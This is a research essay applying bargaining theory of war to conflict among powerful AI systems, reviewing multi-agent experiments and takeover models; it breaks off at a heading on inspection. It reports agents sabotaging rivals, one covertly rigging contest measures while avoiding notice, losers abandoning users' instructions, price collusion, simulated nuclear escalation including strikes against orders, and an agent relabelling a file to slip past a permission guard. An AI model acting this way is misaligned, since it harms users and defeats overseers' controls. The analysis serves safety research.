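# Designing arrangements among multiple powerful AI systems to prevent conflict between them

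## Why powerful agents fight when a deal would leave them all better off

Several very capable AI systems may one day coexist, with different goals and no authority strong enough to keep them from fighting. States have long been in this position, as were cities and leagues of cities before them. They tried inspection, arbitration, promises of mutual defence, common councils and mergers, with mixed results. Whether any of these arrangements would keep the peace among AI systems depends on why agents fight even when they can foresee what they would lose.

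A *party* is an actor that deals with others as a separate power. It can be an AI system, together with all copies of it that pursue the same goals, or a company or state that an AI system acts for. Who bears the losses of a fight depends on whether an AI system acts for itself or for a government, but the arithmetic of bargaining is the same in both cases. A situation is *multipolar* when several parties are strong and none can overrule the rest.

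Parties in that position can bind themselves to one another more or less tightly. In an *alliance*, some of them promise to help one another against outsiders. Under *collective security*, all of them promise to act together against any member that attacks another. A *confederation* is a lasting union with common institutions whose members keep their own forces. In a *federation*, the central government commands force and acts directly on persons as well as through its members. A *joint enforcer* would be a body or AI system that the parties build together and equip to hold all of them to a deal.

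### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) observed that both sides always lose something by fighting, so both would do better to adopt the eventual settlement beforehand. The standard account of war tries to explain why they so often fail to do so. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view of war as failed bargaining has since replaced the older picture of states seeking victory in the field's widely used textbooks.

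Familiar explanations of war include that no world government existed to stop it, that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost, or that it feared a growing neighbour. These explain why fighting looked tempting, but not why the two sides could not find a settlement that both preferred.

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory or, among AI systems, a stock of computing power. Any division gives A some share x and leaves 1 − x to B. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A also loses an amount a from the fighting and B loses an amount b, in the same units as the prize. A's expected gain from a fight is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + b. The divisions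 between those two limits form the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, so the range exists as long as fighting causes any loss.

Suppose A and B can either fight over a prize worth 1 or agree to split it. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, but whoever wins, A would lose 0.10 and B would lose 0.15 from the fighting itself. A fight is therefore worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B on average, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. The width of that range, 0.25, equals the total value that a fight would destroy.

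Now suppose A and B disagree about their strength. A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is 0.5. Fighting would do the same damage as before, but A will accept no less than 0.70 and B will give no more than 0.65, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, the range of acceptable deals vanishes when the gap between the two beliefs (here 0.30) exceeds the combined damage from fighting (here 0.25).

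When fighting would destroy little, conflict is therefore a danger even if nobody is eager for it, because a smaller disagreement is enough to leave no deal that all sides prefer to fighting. The same destruction matters less when the winner stands to gain more, which is worrying if the prize is lasting control over what advanced AI can produce.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) build the same idea of waste into their definition of conflict in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). They define conflict as any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning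 that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes the war in the example, a lawsuit and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. The definition is very broad, whereas the devices that states invented for keeping the peace were mostly aimed at violent conflict, where a single failure may leave no chance to try again. Hammond and colleagues also warn that if AI systems become better at hacking without a matching gain in defence, coercion could take fewer resources and become more common. In the model, this would narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

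### Private information and the reasons to hide it

The difficulty of estimating the odds cannot alone explain why two rational sides disagree about them. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that two fully rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, it must be because of *private information*, meaning that one party knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Sharing that information would reveal a deal and spare both sides the fight, but in Fearon's account they withhold or misrepresent it because each also wants good terms. A party that exaggerates its strength or its will to fight may win concessions, and a party that plans a surprise attack has reason to hide it.

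Agents can fight even when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose both sides put A's chance at 0.6, but A doesn't know how much damage a fight would do to B. The damage is either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability, and A makes one demand that B must accept or resist by force. B will accept a demand for 0.65 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.90 only if the damage would be 0.30. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.50 to A. Demanding 0.90 brings A 0.70 on average, more than the certain 0.65, so a rational A makes that demand despite an even chance of war.

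B cannot fix this by talking. If its cost of fighting were high, B would gain by claiming it was low. A knows this, so A's demand stays the same whatever B announces. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) concludes from models of this kind that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, a good arrangement for peace is one that lowers the odds of war over many crises, and one decade without war proves little about whether it does.

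A claim of strength or resolve is credible when it is backed by an action that a weaker or less determined party would not want to take. States therefore mobilise troops, sign treaties or stake their leaders' reputations in public. These signals are informative because they are risky to send, but for the same reason they can bring on the war that the sender hoped to avoid.

On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that "some blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan was stronger than it looked. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if his forces struck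 at once. Most historians think Japan would have settled for a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and Japan could have proved them only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have spoiled the plan.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI systems to be worse placed than human leaders to judge a rival's strength. He applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and humanity, and points out that benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, that there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and that trained systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. These reasons still apply when both parties are AI systems, though some of his others, such as the difference in speed between human and machine decisions, do not.

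AI agents also have an incentive to mislead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, among other failures, agents that misreport their need for a shared resource to get more of it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats AI agents' promises as cheap talk because people can start and end agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. However, Hammond and colleagues think AI systems may be able to let one another inspect them in ways no government can, though they add that many results in this area are still theoretical.

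### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two parties can agree on every fact and still fight if they face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because both know that one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings often make cooperation pay because a cheat can expect retaliation, but here the first betrayal kills the victim, who then cannot retaliate.

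How much harm this does depends on the size of the first-strike advantage. Suppose that A, in the worked example, wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then attack unless peace gives it at least 0.65. B will attack unless it keeps at least 0.40, which leaves A at most 0.60. Again, no deal satisfies both, because the advantage of moving first (0.30) exceeds the combined costs of fighting (0.25). Fearon doubted that many wars fit this extreme case. Even in 1914, when leaders exaggerated the value of attack, they had been living in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable deals and so leave less room for every other kind of mistake.

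Growth creates a commitment problem too. A *preventive war* is an attack by a party that expects to be weaker later. The rising party would gladly promise to limit its future demands, since it does not want to fight while it is still weak. But once strong, it would gain by demanding more, and if the shift in power is large enough relative to the losses from war, nothing it can concede today makes up for that. In Fearon's account, the declining party attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. A related problem arises when the prize is itself a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were for Israel and Syria in 1967. Computing power is such a prize for AI systems, so any division of it also changes their bargaining power in the next negotiation.

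Scholars disagree about whether private information or commitment problems matter more. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argues that formal theorists have relied too heavily on private information. If it were the only problem, wars should end quickly, because fighting teaches each side what the other can do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell also thinks that the informational explanation misreads 1939. The more British leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the surer they became that they would rather fight than satisfy him, so a wrong guess about how large a concession he would accept does not explain their decision to go to war. This matters for AI because much of the optimism about peace among AI systems rests on their openness to inspection. If Powell is right, perfect openness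 would remove private information as a cause of war but leave commitment problems unsolved.

Some prizes seem impossible to divide, and theorists have often listed this as a separate cause of conflict. The Franco-Prussian war's immediate dispute was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. If the only possible outcomes give A everything or nothing, neither may fall inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains much. One party can pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The parties can also link one issue to another, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families apparently drew lots for construction contracts to avoid internal wars.

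Powell takes the idea of drawing lots further. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one that also inflicts losses on both sides. Suppose A and B draw lots instead, with A winning six times in ten. The draw is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, against 0.50 and 0.25 from fighting, so a better deal exists even here. But the parties have no assurance that the loser will accept the result. Powell therefore counts two causes of war between rational parties and treats indivisibility as a case of the commitment problem. For anyone designing an arrangement among AI systems, effort spent on making a loser abide by the draw does more good than effort spent on clever ways to divide the prize.

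### Divided, mistaken and spiteful parties

The model treats each side as a single rational actor, but real governments are made up of many people and don't always act rationally. Fearon left these problems out on purpose, to find out whether war could happen without them, but he said he considered leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs very important in practice. If the people who decide on each side bear only a fifth of the costs, the range of deals they prefer to war shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. AI systems that act for companies or states would inherit this distortion from whoever instructs them. A system acting for itself might be closer to the model's single rational actor, provided that all its copies keep sharing its goals.

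Analysts with identical evidence can also reach different conclusions by mistake, because the world is too complicated for them. Fearon sets this aside as bounded rationality, but it may be harder to set aside among AI systems. Stefan Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that systems from separate developers could start with different prior beliefs because of accidents of training, such as a network's random initial settings. No rule of reason singles out one set of priors as correct, so two such systems could share everything they know and still disagree about who would win.

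Spite can also make a deal harder to reach. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Suppose that A in the worked example counts every unit that B receives as half a unit lost to itself. A's minimum rises from 0.50 to about 0.58, which still leaves room for a deal. If B has the same attitude towards A, B's limit drops from 0.75 to about 0.67, and the range of deals that both would accept is a third of its original width. If each counts every unit the other receives as a full unit lost to itself, the range shrinks to a single point.

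An agent that enjoyed fighting for its own sake would be even worse, since the puzzle assumes that fighting harms those who fight. Inspection does not help against preferences like these, except perhaps by revealing them. Either developers have to keep them out during training, or rivals have to make an attack hopeless.

### Why aligned systems can still fight

AI systems might fight each other even if every developer achieved alignment, the goal of much AI safety work. Torges takes alignment to mean that a system tries to do, or in fact does, what its developers want. He illustrates the problem with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments were both aligned with human values in a broad sense, since each would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe. They came to the brink of that war anyway, over stakes so much smaller than the danger that, in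 his view, either side would probably have preferred complete surrender to the worst outcome.

The analogy is limited because the crisis ended peacefully, and we cannot infer from one near miss how often such confrontations go wrong. But the argument does not really depend on the frequency. Aligned systems serve their owners' wishes, so if the owners want different things, the systems will bring that disagreement into their dealings with one another, along with the private information and broken promises that come with it. Hammond and colleagues also conclude that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge. Torges allows one exception, where the systems have identical goals and this is common knowledge between them, but he thinks this is unlikely in a multipolar world.

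Greater intelligence could help powerful agents reach a deal, but it may not prevent conflict. More intelligent negotiators can search through more possible settlements, and Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems could also monitor agreements or act as mediators. They do not expect this to be enough, because the selfish motives that drive a conflict also give each actor a reason to use AI for its own advantage. They compare this to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would not be guaranteed to keep the peace, partly because each could insist on a different rule for deciding which of the many acceptable deals is fair.

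Jesse Clifton worries in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a fight that is ruinous for people might do very little harm to the AI systems. The bargaining model leaves this out because the range between A and B reflects only their own losses. If most of the damage falls on bystanders, A and B have less reason to avoid fighting.

### One dominant system or many

All this assumes that several strong parties exist. Some people expect a single AI system to gain control before any rival can resist, which would leave no one to make peace with. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call the question of how likely this is the polarity problem. They start from the premise that a power-seeking system has good reason to disable every potential rival as soon as it can.

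Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model depends on three lengths of time: how long the first system needs to prepare an attack, how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. The first system ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single victor is practically certain in the model. With an average lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability drops to about 0.3 percent. They lean towards thinking cases like the first are more likely. They cite cybersecurity research in which attackers have the advantage at low levels of investment, because a defender must find nearly all the vulnerabilities and an attacker needs only one. They also note that defence may catch up as spending grows, and that more competing projects mean shorter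 lags.

The model leaves out bargaining, and whether that is a fault depends on how lopsided the contest is. If A is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, its minimum demand is the entire prize. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills. Arrangements for peace are useful in the wide range of intermediate cases, where the stronger party still has something to lose.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems to one. If each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single victor has only that chance of sharing them, while a large population would include some systems that advocate for humanity and could form coalitions with people. They concede that a single system could be better if the many fought persistently and people became civilian casualties. Their argument therefore depends on peace among the systems, and they do not show how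 to secure it.

Even a world heading toward one dominant system would probably pass through a dangerous stage with several parties. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that private information and above all commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state in that period that is close to a decisive strategic advantage and knows whether it would use it to override its rival's sovereignty. The rival does not know, and may attack while it still can. Parties might also reach a single system by agreement, as Torges proposes for developers who could build one jointly, but they would first have to settle what it should do.

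### What an arrangement would have to do

The causes of failure translate into a set of jobs. No single device is likely to do all of them.

- Let parties check one another's claims about strength and intentions without handing a rival the means to win.
- Select one settlement from the many that would serve, and deal with later quarrels about what it requires.
- Keep a bargain worth honouring while one party grows faster than the rest.
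- Reduce the gain from striking first.
- Bring help to a party under attack, from its allies or from everyone, reliably enough that a would-be attacker counts on it.
- Hold the loser of a ruling or a draw to the result, if necessary through a joint enforcer, and keep that enforcer from becoming the new danger.
- Make the parties take account of harm to people who have no seat at the table.

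## What AI agents do when their goals clash, with and without rules

Developers can already turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a computer's command line, and giving it a task to pursue for hours. When people give their agents incompatible tasks, the agents face a small version of the conflicts in the bargaining model, and researchers can repeat the experiment hundreds of times. The agents in these experiments act on behalf of a user, a company or an invented state. They are far weaker than systems that might one day bargain for themselves, and researchers can switch them off.

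### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind among copies of Claude, the company's language model. Three copies of the same version each had their own computer and access to a fourth, which held a program. Each had orders to rewrite that program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each version of the model. Only one rewrite could become the live program, so there seemed to be no way to split the result between them.

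Every version soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction. The agents shut one another out of the shared computer, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own, using increasingly aggressive methods. Nobody had told them to obstruct anyone. Each knew only its own orders, so the conflict was largely a case of private information. Agents that recognised the clash of orders often stopped fighting, left written apologies with the code, removed the sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

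Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all of them agreed on a way to stop; and unresolved. Mythos 5, one of the most capable versions in the test, reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved, and dozens had not settled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

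The 98 percent includes episodes that began with a victory by force, so it does not show that smarter agents are more peaceful. Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, often locked their rivals out first, then in some episodes reversed the lockout and made a truce. Anthropic infers that skill and willingness to cooperate are separate traits, and that more capable models can use force sooner. The peaceful ending depended on the lockout being reversible. The winner in Fearon's example of the two gunslingers cannot undo the victory, and neither could an AI system that destroyed a rival's hardware or deleted its copies.

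In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest in which each would build its version and the one that performed best would become the live program. The agent working in the programming language Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The other two lost, conceded gracefully and stopped following their users' instructions.

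The contest worked like Powell's draw of lots, and the losers accepted the result although nobody forced them to. But the odds depended on who chose the measures, so the agents could also compete over the procedure, and the shrewdest agent won that competition without the others objecting. The losers' acceptance ended the conflict, but the users who wanted Go or TypeScript had not agreed to any contest. A government whose AI system gave up something valuable on those terms would probably disown the deal. Peace would then depend on the government's willingness to lose, which this experiment did not test.

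There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising from the truces. All three agents were copies of one model, so they presumably had similar ideas of what counts as a fair test. Agents from rival developers might be slower to recognise each other's proposals as fair. The agents could also appeal to a human, which is not an option for parties with no authority above them. And the loser gave up only a programming job, a far smaller sacrifice than its own survival.

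### What likeness does to a group

Anthropic found in other experiments that copies of a model tend to do the same thing at the same moment. Of 30 agents that started work together on a computer game, 18 gave their first piece of the project the same name. This similarity can make agreement very easy. In a simulated market, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

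This kept the peace among the sellers at the buyers' expense. The agents' similarity led to a worse result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their rewards. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

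That last result has the same structure as the exhausted fishery, which Hammond and colleagues count as a conflict. It also bears on how many independent parties a multipolar world would really contain. If several powers run systems built on the same model, those systems could all misjudge the value of striking first in the same way at the same time.

Some of the newer models avoided clashes by working separately. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together, the older models wrote conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and finished most of its work. Separating agents is a reasonable way to prevent conflict when they don't need each other's resources, but it helps less when they all draw on the same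 scarce resource.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures what a group of users loses when each has a separate agent instead of all sharing one. In each of its four settings, several users want things from one limited resource. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing. In the second, four programmers want their corrections added to a shared program before a deadline. In the third, patients need urgent appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full, and in the fourth, friends share a food order or a holiday booking. The separate agents are not told to compete, and useful compromises are available.

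The separate agents did worse in every setting. The table shows the results for Opus 5. The percentages are shares of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for all | One agent each, able to talk | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | An extra agent that directs the others and ranks jobs by value |
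| Program changes | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority, with the last job dropped (97%) |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | Firmer instructions about booking and acting on information (95%) |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the success of separate agents | About half the success of one agent | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages |

Little of this was fighting. In the budget setting, agents in larger teams were less likely to act at all. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's view at the decisive moment only about half to two thirds of the time. Hammond and colleagues would call much of this miscoordination, even though the users' goals differed.

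Some behavior was closer to conflict. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. In the group orders, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65 to 77 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Another language model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

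Paliskara and colleagues tried two kinds of team leader as fixes in the budget setting, one that alone could change the jobs and one that could only give advice. Teams with either kind of leader did better than the leaderless team at every size. This suggests that the agents needed someone to pick one plan out of many, which is the second job on the list of what an arrangement would have to do, but did not always need someone to force them to follow it. With 16 users, however, even a leader told to rank jobs by value did not outperform a single agent that served everyone.

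An institution has to match the cause of the failure, and having a leader barely helped when the problem was a message that arrived too late. Among group orders that Opus 5 had previously got wrong, running the episode again corrected 45.5 percent, and letting only a leader place the order corrected 47.4 percent. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages corrected 73.1 percent.

All these agents had reason to accept a leader, since none expected it to turn against them, and the researchers had appointed it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader may not be available in systems that arise on their own. A shared goal does not prevent every problem either. Anthropic has found that teams of agents with a common goal reach more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does.

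### Simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Some nations wanted to change the international order and others to preserve it. The researchers ran five models through three starting scenarios, with ten runs per model in each scenario, and scored every action from −2 for easing tension to 60 for a nuclear attack.

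All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline over the two weeks. Even when no nation had attacked another beforehand, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up military capacity. Nuclear strikes made up roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, a version that was not trained to follow instructions or behave safely, chose them about 7 percent of the time. These models are long obsolete, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is more informative because it suggests that a developer can change how readily a system escalates.

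In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

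At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of games escalated to threats of a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. The models never chose any of the eight actions that would have conceded something to the opponent, even symbolically, though they sometimes reduced the violence when losing. Threats rarely worked either, as the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time after a move at the nuclear level.

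The models' behavior in the games matched several parts of bargaining theory. In every game about a shift in power, Payne found that the models reasoned they should act before the balance moved, which is the logic of preventive war. Their announcements were also unreliable in the way that leads bargaining theory to discount mere talk. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents did not adjust to the pattern. Believable threats did not guarantee caution either. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

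Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back and its opponents learned to exploit this, but it won 75 percent of games with a fixed end. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth, just before time ran out. After the last turn, opponents can no longer retaliate and a good reputation has no further use. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of each scenario's story, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any truce or treaty between AI systems that has a known expiry date. It also shows why a long record of restraint is weak evidence about what a system will do when it faces certain defeat.

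The high rates of violence are a poor estimate of what the same models would do if a war destroyed something they were trying to keep, because the game left almost no room for a deal. Every game produced a winner, the prize was territory, and the scenarios described some players' opportunity as one that might never return, so the shared losses from war counted for little. Players also had no way to bind themselves to a move they had announced.

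Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without an opponent, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models for advice in 151 situations written by international relations specialists, 76 of which concerned a crisis or war. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM). The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of these prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

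Rates of 8 to 23 percent look much milder than Payne's, but small rates add up. If two players each chose a nuclear threat or strike on 8 percent of turns, independently of what had happened before, the chance that at least one of them would do so within 15 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would be 92 percent. Real decisions are not independent, and a provoked opponent may well be more likely to escalate. Single questions can reveal a model's leanings, but lasting peace requires a system to choose restraint repeatedly.

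Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The paper argues that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control treaty between two states that relied on such models. The argument relies heavily on simulations, but the underlying worry is sound, because a state that acts through an AI system can keep its promises only to the extent that it controls the system.

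### Written rules and automatic penalties

The agents in these crises had no enforceable rules, so researchers have begun to study what happens when agents do have them. Instructions alone have a mixed record. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic gave some groups fixed roles and others a chief executive, but neither made much difference compared with telling the agents to work together. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees. When the researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the bargaining results more than the instructions did. In the clinic, however, firmer instructions made the agents' performance nearly perfect. They may have worked much better than job titles because they told each agent what to do in a decision that came up repeatedly.

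Penalties are a stronger tool. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of agents with a "governance graph", a public set of rules that specifies who may do what, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how to record the evidence. They aim to make obedience the most profitable choice, so that safety does not depend on whether an agent has internalized the rules.

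A companion experiment, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the idea on collusion. Language models ran firms in a Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. Firms can collude by dividing the products among themselves, so that each has one nearly to itself. Some markets had no rules, some had a prompt that prohibited collusion, and some had published rules that a program enforced while the agents traded, with a log that nobody could alter. The enforced rules reduced collusion compared with both the prompt and no rules.

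*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the rules. An agent needed work done on a confidential file and could use a specialist inside or outside its organisation, but sending the file out without approval broke the rules. The outside specialist was always worth 10 points, while the inside one ranged from 10 down to 2. The study ran 384 episodes under each set of rules.

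With no rule, the agent sent the file out improperly in 12 percent of episodes, and in about 21 percent when the inside option was worst. A short written rule reduced the overall rate to 7 percent. A detailed rule reduced it to zero, and the agent made no attempts. An automatic guard that checked the file's original permissions also allowed no violations, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes. The agent then finished the work properly in 44 of those episodes, so blocking an attempt did not have to end cooperation.

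A second automatic guard checked the permission currently attached to the file. It missed 22 violations, all of which came after the agent had converted or relabelled the file, which made its permission look more generous. DeepSeek V3.2 was responsible for 18 of them, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole. An enforcer of a treaty between AI systems would have the same weakness if it relied on records that the parties could edit.

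A written rule was enough in the file experiment but not in the market, most likely because the agent gave up little by obeying it. Abdullah X always let the agent ask for approval, which earned 9 points instead of 10, whereas firms that refuse to collude give up profits in every round. Rivals that keep an arms treaty may give up far more, so the market result is probably the better guide to how they would treat a promise with no penalty for breaking it. The file experiment also had no rivals, since a single agent made all the decisions.

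In both experiments, the program that applied the penalties also ran the world in which the agents acted, so they could not attack it, bribe it or leave. No treaty has that advantage. The results therefore show what a joint enforcer might achieve once it exists and is stronger than everyone it governs, but they do not explain how mistrustful parties would build it or keep it in check. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes holding the people or organisations behind an agent responsible, because the agent itself may have no lasting reputation to lose, but this remedy is unavailable for a system that acts for itself.

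### Punishment without a referee

An older experiment comes closer to a world without a central authority, because the players had to punish betrayal themselves. János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022 as *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven powers compete for control of Europe. They need one another's help to advance, but they write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so any of them can break a promise without warning.

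DeepMind's agents could offer each other contracts that restricted their next moves. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them did better than agents that could not. The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts, and those that did gained at the expense of those that kept them. As a defence, the researchers tried two other types of agent. One stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract. The other also tried to worsen the offender's position for the rest of the game. This active punishment greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, so agents mostly kept them.

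These agents were not language models, and their contracts were much simpler than a treaty. Still, the experiment suggests that parties can sustain agreements without a joint enforcer if enough of them are willing to punish violations. But that result depends on conditions that the game and the experiment provided. The victim of a betrayal in Diplomacy normally survives the turn and can retaliate, but an AI system facing a decisive first strike might be unable to. The agents also punished because the researchers had built them to, whereas a real party might prefer to leave that burden to others. And every broken contract in Diplomacy becomes visible as soon as the players reveal their moves. If a rival trained a stronger system in secret, or hid its preparations for an attack, the others would not know to punish it until it was ready.

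## Inspection: making promises that rivals can check

In the board game Diplomacy, every betrayal comes to light at the end of the turn. Arms programmes and AI training have no such moment, so parties that want a deal to last have to let their rivals inspect what they are building.

Rivals want to know several things about each other. If A knows B's present strength, the two are less likely to disagree about who would win a conflict. If A can also see whether B is secretly arming or preparing an attack, A has some reason to believe B's promise not to. A would like to know B's intentions as well, but inspectors have never been much help with that, because a missile depot looks the same whether or not the government that owns it means to fire.

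Openness has drawbacks, though. A party that proves it would suffer badly in a war invites its rival to demand more. Inspectors who locate a party's missiles also learn where to aim an attack. And a plan of attack or defence may stop working once the other side knows about it.

### The two limits on inspection

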